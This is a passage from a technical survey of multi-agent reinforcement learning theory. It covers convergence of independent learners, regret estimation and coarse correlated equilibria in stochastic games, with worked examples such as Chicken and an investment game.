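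The agents also need a tolerance smaller than the smallest non-zero gap between two optimal Q-values in the same state, across all deterministic policies of the other agents. An agent that sees only its own costs cannot compute this gap in advance. The algorithm does not need a shared timetable, but someone still has to choose suitable parameters.

### Enough exploration gives a unique limit

In a repeated game, independent learners can be made to converge by keeping the temperature high. Aamal Hussain and colleagues proved in 2023 that smoothed Q-learning has a unique limit when agents explore enough, and work from 2025 extends the analysis to agents connected by random networks. The limit is an equilibrium of a perturbed game in which each agent also gets a bonus for randomising. Ozdaglar and colleagues call it a Nash distribution, and it is also known as a quantal response equilibrium.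 It satisfies

$$p_k(i)\propto\exp\big(u_k(i,p_{-k})/\theta\big)\qquad\text{for every agent }k\text{ and action }i.$$

In Chicken, a higher temperature $\theta$ helps the learners converge. If the other driver dares with probability $x$, daring earns $1-3x$ more than giving way. A change in $x$ therefore changes this gap three times as much, and the smoothed response changes by at most $1/(4\theta)$ times the change in the gap. The combined response is a contraction if $\theta>3/4$, so the drivers converge to a single pair of strategies. When $\theta$ is below about 0.73, there are three pairs in which each strategy is the smoothed response to the other.

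This calculation assumes that a driver's two action values move at the same rate, as they do on average when the driver divides its steps by the action probabilities. Ordinary Q-learning updates them at different rates. But if $\theta>3.5$, the map from one full table to the next is still a contraction in the largest error, so the values converge even when their rates differ. Ordinary independent Q-learning therefore converges in repeated Chicken if the drivers explore heavily.

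High temperatures move the limit away from the correlated equilibria. At $\theta=1$, each driver dares about 43% of the time and earns 4.16, compared with 14/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. Its regret for daring stays at about 0.12. In general, an agent with $m$ actions can have regret up to $\theta\ln m$ at the limit. The exploration needed also grows with the number of agents that affect one another. If a driver plays Chicken against ten neighbours at once and adds up the payoffs, the simple bound rises from 3/4 to 7.5.

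### Estimating regrets from rewards alone

A payoff-only learner has to estimate its regrets, which Hart and Mas-Colell's reinforcement procedure does by reweighting rewards.

Suppose the agent chooses actions with probabilities $p$ and gets reward $u$. Its estimate of the stage's contribution to the regret for playing $i$ instead of $j$ is

$$\hat C(i,j)=\begin{cases}-u&\text{if it played }i,\\[2pt]\dfrac{p(i)}{p(j)}\,u&\text{if it played }j,\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

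If the others draw their actions from $y$, independently of the agent's current draw, the mean of this estimate is

$$-p(i)\,u(i,y)+p(j)\,\frac{p(i)}{p(j)}\,u(j,y)=p(i)\big[u(j,y)-u(i,y)\big].$$

This equals the average contribution when the agent sees everything, so the mean field of the regret matrix is unchanged, even though individual estimates can be badly wrong.

Reweighting also corrects the uneven updating within a state. Averages of raw rewards compare rewards from the stages in which the agent played $i$ with rewards from the different stages in which it played $j$. After reweighting, both terms estimate payoffs over the same stages, and the whole regret matrix can use one step size. All its entries then move at the same average rate, as the cancellation in regret matching requires.

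The noise depends on exploration because the agent divides by $p(j)$. Suppose a driver gives way with probability 0.95 and dares with probability 0.05, while the other driver always gives way. The true average contribution to the first driver's regret for giving way is 0.95. Its estimate is $-6$ in stages where it gives way and $19\cdot7=133$ in stages where it dares, with a variance of about 918. To estimate the average with a standard error of 0.1, the driver needs about 92,000 stages, compared with five if it sees the other driver's actions.

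Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the mean unchanged and can reduce the noise. With 6 subtracted, the driver needs about 1,700 stages. Halving the probability of a rare action still roughly doubles the variance. If exploration with probability $\epsilon$ leaves regret of order $\epsilon$ and noise of order $1/\sqrt{\epsilon n}$, the best balance is $\epsilon\approx n^{-1/3}$. Regret then shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, more slowly than the $n^{-1/2}$ that regret matching achieves with observed actions.

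In a stochastic game, an agent could replace $u$ with the reward plus an estimate of the discounted future value. This would give all its regrets in a state the same average rate without a joint-action table. But it would not settle which equilibrium determines the future values, so the gap in the CNRQ proof would remain.

### General games without stationary policies

*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) proves that independent learners can reach approximate coarse correlated equilibria in quasi-polynomial time in all finite discounted games. For a fixed discount factor, the exponent in the running time grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. The equilibrium is a distribution over policies that vary with the stage. No agent gains much by replacing its policy throughout, even with one that depends on the whole history.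 The result does not extend to correlated equilibria, in which an agent may react to its recommended action.

The agents play episodes of $H$ stages and then restart. Discounting makes later stages unimportant, so $H$ can be finite. Each agent keeps a separate strategy for every state and stage and gradually shifts it towards actions with lower expected cost. The step sizes increase from the first stage to the last. Early strategies affect how often play reaches later states, so changing them slowly makes the learning problem at later stages more stable. After $T$ episodes, the error is of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$.

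In the basic version, each agent learns the exact expected cost of each of its actions after every episode. In a second version, each agent uses only its own trajectory. This version requires every state to have a minimum probability under all exploring policies. It also requires all agents to hold their policies fixed for the same blocks of episodes, a shared timetable that Yongacoglu and colleagues avoid.

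The basic version's guaranteed running time exceeds $10^{32}$ episodes even for a small game with two players, two actions each, a discount factor of 1/2 and a tolerance of 0.1, where six stages are enough. In simulations of four small games, the gap to equilibrium shrank within 1,000 episodes with exact costs and within 500,000 with trajectories alone.

Yorulmaz and colleagues also show that a polynomial-time method is unlikely. If a standard PPAD problem takes exponential time (the "ETH for PPAD" hypothesis), no polynomial-time algorithm can find, for every discounted game, a list of polynomially many policies whose uniform mixture is a coarse correlated equilibrium to inverse-polynomial accuracy. This holds even for a centralized algorithm given all the rewards and transition probabilities, so the agents' lack of information is not the only obstacle.

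## What can be proved when play never settles?

There is no general proof that learners reach a stationary equilibrium, and even an approximate one is PPAD-hard to find. One alternative is to let the policies keep changing and study what conditions their whole path satisfies. D'Andrea and Light do this for agents that learn continuously and asynchronously. Other researchers restrict the game, either by dividing play into episodes of fixed length or by giving each agent a state that only it controls.

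### A regret that follows the policies

In a repeated game, the record of play shows what an agent would have earned by always playing $j$ against the same opposing actions. In a stochastic game, always playing $j$ would have led to different states, and the other agents would have learned from different data, so the record doesn't show how they would then have behaved. As far as D'Andrea and Light know, it is an open question whether decentralised learners in continuing play can keep this kind of regret small.

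They use a more limited comparison. Let $\pi^t$ be the profile at stage $t$, the list of all agents' current policies, under which the agents randomise independently. Suppose agent $k$ plays $j$ in state $s$ once, the others play their current policies, and everyone follows $\pi^t$ for ever afterwards. The agent's gain is

$$g_k(\pi^t;s,j)=\sum_{a_{-k}}\pi^t_{-k}(a_{-k}\mid s)\,Q_k^{\pi^t}\big(s,(j,a_{-k})\big)-V_k^{\pi^t}(s).$$

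The regret after $T$ stages picks the best fixed action for each agent and state in hindsight:

$$G_T=\frac1T\sum_s\sum_k\max\Big(0,\;\max_j\sum_{t\le T:\,s^t=s}g_k(\pi^t;s,j)\Big).$$

D'Andrea and Light call this adaptive Markov coarse regret. Each visit uses the Q-values of the profile in force at that visit, so we don't have to guess how anyone would have learned differently. Because the sum is divided by $T$, a rarely visited state adds little, even if the gains there are large.

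Their investment game shows how this regret can vanish while the policies keep changing. Two firms share a state, which is either low or high. Each firm earns 1 per stage in the high state and nothing in the low state, and investing costs a firm 1/2. In the low state, the chance of moving to the high state is 1/3 if one firm invests and 2/3 if both do. The high state lasts another stage with probability 3/4 whatever the firms do, so investing there has no benefit. The discount factor is 4/5, and values are not scaled by $1-\rho$.

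Suppose play alternates, in long spells of equal length, between two profiles. In the first, firm 1 invests with probability 2/3 whenever the state is low and firm 2 never invests. In the second, they swap roles. Firm 1's position in the low state is then:

| | Firm 1 is the investor | Firm 2 is the investor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra value of the high state to firm 1 | 2.31 | 1.73 |
| Gain from investing for certain, once | +0.038 | −0.038 |
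| Gain from not investing, once | −0.077 | 0 |

The high state is worth more to the firm that invests, because it saves that firm the cost. In the first kind of spell, firm 1 would gain by investing more often, and in the second it would lose by the same amount. These gains and losses cancel over time, so the regret tends to zero, but at every moment one of the firms could gain by changing its action.

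### An equilibrium over states and policies

The frequencies with which each state and profile occur together lead to an equilibrium notion that D'Andrea and Light call a Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium (MBCCE). A referee first draws a profile $\pi$ from a lottery and then draws a state according to how often play under $\pi$ visits it. The agents see the state but not the profile. The referee draws actions from $\pi$ and recommends them. Before hearing its recommendation, an agent may commit to a fixed action for this one stage, after which everyone follows $\pi$. The lottery is an MBCCE if no agent expects to gain from this, that is, if

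$$\mathbb E\big[g_k(\pi;s,j)\;\big|\;s\big]\le0$$

for every agent $k$, every action $j$ and every state $s$ that occurs with positive probability.

If the average change in the policies per stage tends to zero, then $G_T$ tends to zero exactly when every limit point of the observed frequencies is an MBCCE. With a single state, an MBCCE is an ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium. If the lottery always picks the same profile and every state has positive probability, that profile is a stationary Nash equilibrium. So if the policies converge, play keeps visiting every state in a positive fraction of stages, and regret tends to zero, then the limit is a stationary Nash equilibrium.

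In the investment game, the equal lottery over the two profiles is an MBCCE, and each firm invests in a third of its visits to the low state. No stationary coarse correlated equilibrium has these averages, because the firms' probabilities of investing in the low state must be $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ in such an equilibrium, as in the stationary Nash equilibria. Correlating the firms' current actions makes no difference, because their costs and their effects on the transition are additive. If both firms invested with probability 1/3 at every visit, each would gain 0.026 by investing for certain once. The lottery avoids this incentive to deviate because the profile it draws also determines who invests later. When play restarts in episodes, MBCCEs in which both firms invest equally often can have any average investment probability from 1/3 to 12/17.

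The notion rules out only a single change of action, which matters more here than for a stationary equilibrium. The one-shot deviation principle applies to a known policy, but the firms do not know which profile the referee has drawn. Suppose firm 1 commits to investing at every visit to the low state. Starting from that state, it gains 0.115 if it was the investor and loses 0.091 if it was not, for an average gain of about 0.012. Investing only once gains it nothing on average. Committing does better because play leaves the low state sooner when firm 2 also invests, so firm 1 makes the unprofitable change less often than the profitable one.

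D'Andrea and Light also prove a converse. If uniformly random play can lead from any state to any other, or if play restarts in episodes, then every MBCCE is approached by some learning algorithms with vanishing regret in each state and vanishing average error in their values. Proving a smaller limit set therefore requires further facts about the particular algorithm.

### Regret at each state plus error in the values

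An agent cannot compute $g_k$ exactly, because it has only estimated values. Let $e_t$ be the largest error in any agent's tables at stage $t$, compared with the correct values for the current profile. Let $R_k(s)$ be the regret in state $s$ according to the agent's own tables: the amount by which the best fixed action would have beaten its policy over all visits to $s$, or zero if no action would have. With $N$ agents,

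$$\Big|\,G_T-\frac1T\sum_{s,k}R_k(s)\Big|\le\frac{2N}{T}\sum_{t\le T}e_t.$$

The proof replaces the correct values with the estimated ones. This changes the values of the fixed action and the current policy by at most $e_t$ each, so each gain changes by at most $2e_t$. Each stage contributes to one state and to all $N$ agents. With two agents and an average error of 0.01, for example, the two measures of regret differ by at most 0.04.

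Each agent's learning therefore splits into two familiar tasks: running a no-regret rule in every state and accurately evaluating the current joint policy. Neither requires the policies to converge.

### The asynchronous actor-critic

An actor-critic is a learner that stores a policy, the actor, separately from the values that judge it, the critic. In the version of D'Andrea and Light, each agent keeps a Q-value for every joint action, a value for every state and its own policy. It sees the state, the joint action and its own reward, so it is an uncoupled learner like a CNRQ agent. When the agents have played $a$ in state $s$ and the game moves to $s'$, agent $k$ makes three updates:

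1. It moves $Q_k(s,a)$ towards $u_k(s,a)+\rho V_k(s')$, with a step proportional to $\nu(s,a)^{-b}$.
2. It moves $V_k(s)$ towards $\sum_i\pi_k(i\mid s)\,Q_k(s,(i,a_{-k}))$, with a step proportional to $\phi(s)^{-b}$.
3. It gives the scores $Q_k(s,(i,a_{-k}))$ for all its actions $i$ to a no-regret rule, which changes $\pi_k$ in state $s$ by at most a constant times $\phi(s)^{-c}$.

As before, $\nu(s,a)$ and $\phi(s)$ count visits to the joint action and to the state. The exponents satisfy $\tfrac12<b<c<1$, so the values update faster than the policies, the reverse of CNRQ. The second update averages over the agent's own policy but uses the other agents' actual actions, which serve as samples of policies the agent cannot see.

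The no-regret rule can be Hedge, which weights each action by the exponential of its accumulated score, or projected gradient ascent, among others. Different agents can use different rules. The regret matching in CNRQ doesn't qualify, because its mixture can jump when all regrets are small.

At stage $t$, an agent picks a random action with probability $\epsilon_t=1/\ln(e+t)$, which falls to zero, and otherwise follows $\pi_k$. The probability is still 0.072 after a million stages and 0.036 after a trillion. With this schedule, the errors $e_t$, the regret per visit in every state and $G_T$ all converge to zero with probability one. The regret per visit converges to zero even in a state whose share of the stages goes to zero.

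The proof first holds the profile fixed. Updating the Q-values then scales errors in the state values by $\rho$, but the state values are plain averages of Q-values, so updating them doesn't shrink errors. The proof therefore weights errors in the state values by $\sqrt\rho$, so that both updates shrink the largest weighted error by a factor of $\sqrt\rho$. The fixed point is the correct evaluation of the profile, and it changes at most in proportion to a change in the profile. Because the policies move slowly, the values follow a single moving point, which avoids CNRQ's difficulty with equilibrium selection.

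### Visits without a fixed floor

Perkins and Leslie's theorem requires a fixed visitation floor $\tau>0$, which this learner lacks because its exploration fades. D'Andrea and Light derive the necessary visits from a property of the game: if all agents acted uniformly at random, play could get from any state to any other.

Let $d$ be the largest number of transitions that the shortest route between two states requires. From any history, play can reach a given state within $d$ transitions and then produce a given joint action there. In the worst case, all $N$ agents have to explore at each of these $d+1$ stages and happen to pick the right actions. The probability of success is therefore at least a constant times

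$$\epsilon_t^{\,N(d+1)}.$$

By a concentration argument, each joint action in each state then receives at least a constant times $t\,\epsilon_t^{N(d+1)}$ visits by stage $t$, and the probabilities that this bound fails have a finite sum over $t$. The bound falls to zero as a share of all stages, but the number of visits still grows almost in proportion to $t$ because $\epsilon_t$ falls only logarithmically.

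This replaces an assumption about behaviour during learning with one about the game, which is easier to check. For instance, the new assumption fails in repeated Chicken where a crash ends the game for good, because play can't return to the state before the crash.

### How the values track a moving policy

The proof divides the run into blocks. A block must be long enough for every entry to change substantially but short enough for the policies to stay almost the same. Late in the run, an entry needs roughly $t^b$ updates to make substantial progress, since each step is at least of order $t^{-b}$. To guarantee this many visits, the block has length

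$$m_t\approx\frac{t^b}{\epsilon_{2t}^{\,N(d+1)}}.$$

The policies change by at most about $m_tt^{-c}$ in this time, up to logarithmic factors. This tends to zero because $b<c$. If $E$ is the error in the values at the start of the block and $E'$ the error at the end, then

$$E'\le qE+C\,(\text{policy movement}+\text{exploration}+\text{noise}),$$

with constants $C$ and $q<1$. All three terms in the bracket vanish over time, so the errors do too. Entries that play visits often receive many more updates in the same block. This does no harm, since each update only averages an old value with a new target. The agents don't need to know about the blocks and never pause their learning for them.

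For two agents with $d=1$, the proof's blocks are impractically long. Ignoring the constants, each block is longer than the run before it until about stage $4.5\cdot10^{15}$ with $b=0.6$, and until about stage $3\cdot10^{11}$ with $b$ close to 1/2. The values may track the policies much earlier in practice, but the proof does not establish this.

### The guaranteed rate

For a bound at finite times, exploration has to fall faster, as $\epsilon_t=(t+1)^{-r}$. D'Andrea and Light prove that the expected regret is then at most a constant times $T^{-r}$ for any exponent

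$$r<\frac{1}{2N(d+1)+4}.$$

The requirements of the two tasks together limit $r$. Let $K=N(d+1)$. The no-regret rules leave an average regret of order $T^{c-1}$, which is small enough if $1-c\ge r$. A block has length of order $T^{b+Kr}$, so the policy movement within it is small enough if $c-b-Kr\ge r$. Adding the two conditions gives $(K+2)\,r\le1-b$, where $b$ must exceed 1/2.

| Agents | Longest shortest route $d$ | Exponent below | To halve the bound, multiply the stages by more than |
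|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/12 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/20 | 1 million |
| 2 | 5 | 1/28 | 268 million |
| 10 | 1 | 1/44 | 17 trillion |

The general formula can be too pessimistic for a particular game. In the investment game, exploration by one firm is enough to reach the high state, and play leaves that state without any exploration. Only the final joint action requires both firms to explore. The worst case is therefore $\epsilon_t^3$ instead of $\epsilon_t^4$, which allows exponents up to 1/10 and reduces the factor to 1,024. It is an open question whether a sharper analysis could improve the general rate.

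### When average play is nearly a stationary equilibrium

Averaging the joint actions the agents played in each state gives a single stationary distribution per state. This average need not be a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, because averaging the policies changes the future values, and in the investment game it is not one. D'Andrea and Light bound the resulting error by how much the change in future values can affect the gain from a deviation.

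The error is small if no agent has much influence on the transitions. Suppose $N$ users draw on a common resource that is either in good condition or degraded. The average use affects the transition probabilities with slope at most $L$, and every transition probability lies between $p$ and $1-p$. In the long run, the average of play is a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of at most

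$$\frac{2\rho L}{N\,[1-\rho(1-2p)]}.$$

For $\rho=0.9$, $L=0.5$ and $p=0.1$, the error bound is about $3.2/N$, with rewards between 0 and 1 and values multiplied by $1-\rho$. The error is at most 0.032 for 100 users, but the bound is uninformative for two. The hardness results still hold because the accuracy depends on the number of agents and can't be chosen freely for a given game.

### Restarting play removes the coverage problem

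D'Andrea and Light analyse a second learner, which updates its policy only between episodes. After each stage, the episode ends with probability $1-\rho$, and the next one starts from a random state. When an episode ends, each agent multiplies its total reward by the gradient of the log-probability of its own actions, and moves its policy in that direction. This method, REINFORCE, needs only the states and the agent's own actions and rewards, so it works for payoff-only learners.

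After $E$ episodes, the expected regret is at most a universal constant times

$$\frac{N\,m^{3/2}\sqrt{S}}{1-\rho}\,E^{-1/3},$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $m$ the largest number of actions of any agent. Halving the bound takes eight times as many episodes, whatever the number of agents or the distance between states. No assumption about reaching states is necessary. The learner never builds a value table, so poor data about one state can't distort the values of others, and a rarely visited state contributes little to the regret.

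The required number of episodes is polynomial in the size of the game, the accuracy and $1/(1-\rho)$. An approximate MBCCE is therefore much easier to find than a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, unless PPAD problems are easy. Even so, if the universal constant is 1, two agents with two actions each, four states and $\rho=0.9$ need about 1.4 billion episodes to reduce the bound to 0.1. The agents must also restart together and change their policies at the same time.

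### Policies that change with the stage

If every episode has exactly $H$ stages, an agent can learn a separate policy for each stage. The last stage has no future payoffs, so it is an ordinary repeated game. Once play there is nearly in equilibrium, its values provide the future payoffs for the stage before, and so on back to the start. When the game is known, this backward induction makes it easy to compute an equilibrium and avoids the circularity of stationary equilibria.

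V-learning carries out this idea from experience. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, give each agent one value $V_h(s)$ and one policy for every stage $h$ and state $s$, but no Q-values. After receiving reward $u$ and moving to $s'$, the agent updates

$$V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_n)V_h(s)+\alpha_n\big[u+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_n\big],\qquad\alpha_n=\frac{H+1}{H+n},$$

where $n$ counts the visits to $s$ at stage $h$. The bonus $\beta_n$ keeps the value of rarely visited states high and so encourages exploration. A no-regret rule then updates the policy from the payoff of the chosen action alone.

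The step sizes give more weight to recent visits, because updates at early visits used poor estimates of the later stages. With $H=10$, the first half of a long series of visits gets about 1/2,000 of the total weight.

Let $\eta$ be the error tolerance. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Jin and colleagues prove that the agents need

$$\frac{H^5Sm}{\eta^2}\ \text{ episodes for a coarse correlated equilibrium,}\qquad\frac{H^5Sm^2}{\eta^2}\ \text{ for a correlated equilibrium.}$$

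For the second result, the rule in each state must also prevent regret for having played $i$ instead of $j$, as regret matching does. The bounds depend on the largest number of actions any single agent has, not on the number of joint actions. With ten agents and ten actions each, these numbers are 10 and 10 billion. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many episodes.

*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) shows that any algorithm needs at least on the order of $H^3Sm/\eta^2$ episodes to find a coarse correlated equilibrium in two-agent games. When one agent has only one action, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, where this lower bound was already known. V-learning is therefore within a factor of about $H^2$ of the best possible. This factor matters when finite episodes are used to approximate endless discounted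 play. With $\rho=0.9$, an episode needs 44 stages to leave out less than 1% of the discounted weight, and the $H^5$ factor in V-learning's bound is then $44^5$, or about 165 million.

The equilibrium is a policy that the agents assemble after training from all the policies they used, not the play that occurs during learning. They start from a random past episode. At each stage, they pick one of the earlier visits to the current state, use their policies from that visit, and continue from the episode in which it took place. All agents need the same random seed so that they pick the same visits, but training requires no communication.

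The resulting policy depends on the states the agents have passed through, and storing it takes a lot of memory. With $H=10$, four states, two actions and $\eta=0.1$, the formula for coarse correlated equilibria gives 80 million episodes. By the storage bound of Jin and colleagues, each agent would have to store on the order of 6.4 billion numbers. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* presents a different decentralised algorithm, also using shared randomness, whose policy depends only on the stage and the current state. Garrido-Merchán points out that the time and data this algorithm needs are polynomial in all parameters.

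*Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) extends these results by adapting V-learning to games in which an agent's reward depends on its own action and an aggregate of the others' actions. Its bound has the same order as the bound for general games, so the extra structure has not yet produced a faster guarantee.

Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, prove a much faster rate of order $(\log m)^2\log T/T$ after $T$ iterations, where $m$ is the number of actions. The best earlier rate for coarse correlated equilibria was $(\log T)^5/T$. For correlated equilibria, the known rate has the same dependence on $T$ as the new one but grows like $m^{2.5}$. With 100 actions, $m^{2.5}$ is 100,000, compared with about 21 for $(\log m)^2$.

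In each of these iterations, the agents update every state instead of playing an episode. They use oracles that give the exact expected rewards and transition probabilities under the others' current policies. They therefore avoid the noise and uneven updates that slow learning from visits, both of which V-learning's bound accounts for.

### When each agent controls its own state

Another way to get a fast rate in continuing play is to separate the agents' transitions. In *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026), each agent has a local state, and its next state depends only on its current state and its own action. Rewards can still depend on everyone's states and actions. For example, a household's stored energy depends on its own consumption and the local weather, while the price it pays for electricity depends on total demand.

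The agents maximise their long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum. Each sees only its own local state, actions and rewards, and doesn't know its transition probabilities. When all policies are fixed, an agent's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each local state taking each action. Because the agents' local states evolve independently, the joint frequencies of states and actions are the product of these measures. An agent's average reward is therefore linear in its own measure when the others' measures are fixed, as in a repeated game.

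At every stage, each agent takes one gradient step on its occupancy measure, dividing its reward by the estimated frequency of the state and action that produced it. It also estimates its transition probabilities, but recomputes the range of plausible values only when the number of visits to some state-action pair reaches a power of two. This happens rarely enough that the resulting jumps in the policy don't worsen the rate. The agents don't need common episodes or coordination.

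With high probability, the average regret is of order $T^{-1/2}$ up to logarithmic factors. Regret is measured against every fixed stationary policy that meets the exploration requirement, so it covers permanent changes of behaviour, which MBCCE does not. This comparison still keeps the other agents' policies as they were at each stage. Picking one of the past profiles at random therefore gives an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. The bound depends on the size of each agent's local state space, not on the number of joint states, which grows exponentially with the number of agents.

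Besides independence, the theorem requires the influence of the local chain's starting state to fade at a minimum rate under every stationary policy. Each agent must also keep its estimated share of time in every local state-action pair above a fixed floor $\delta$, which plays the same role as the visitation floor in the asynchronous theory. This floor leaves an error in the equilibrium condition, and the regret bound grows like $\delta^{-3}$ as $\delta$ falls. If the error is proportional to $\delta$, the best choice is $\delta\approx T^{-1/8}$, where $T$ is the number of stages, and the total error shrinks at the same rate. Halving the total error then takes 256 times as many stages rather than four times as many, but this factor doesn't depend on the number of agents.

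The bound also applies only to long runs. With two local states, two actions, $\delta=0.05$ and an expected five stages to visit both states under the worst policy, it first applies after about 400 billion stages.

Etesami does not prove that the policies converge for general rewards. They do converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium if the game has a unique equilibrium and the agents' combined payoff gradients always point towards it. The independence assumption also excludes many games with a shared state. For example, the theorem doesn't cover the downlink test of CNRQ, because all the small stations affect the same queue.
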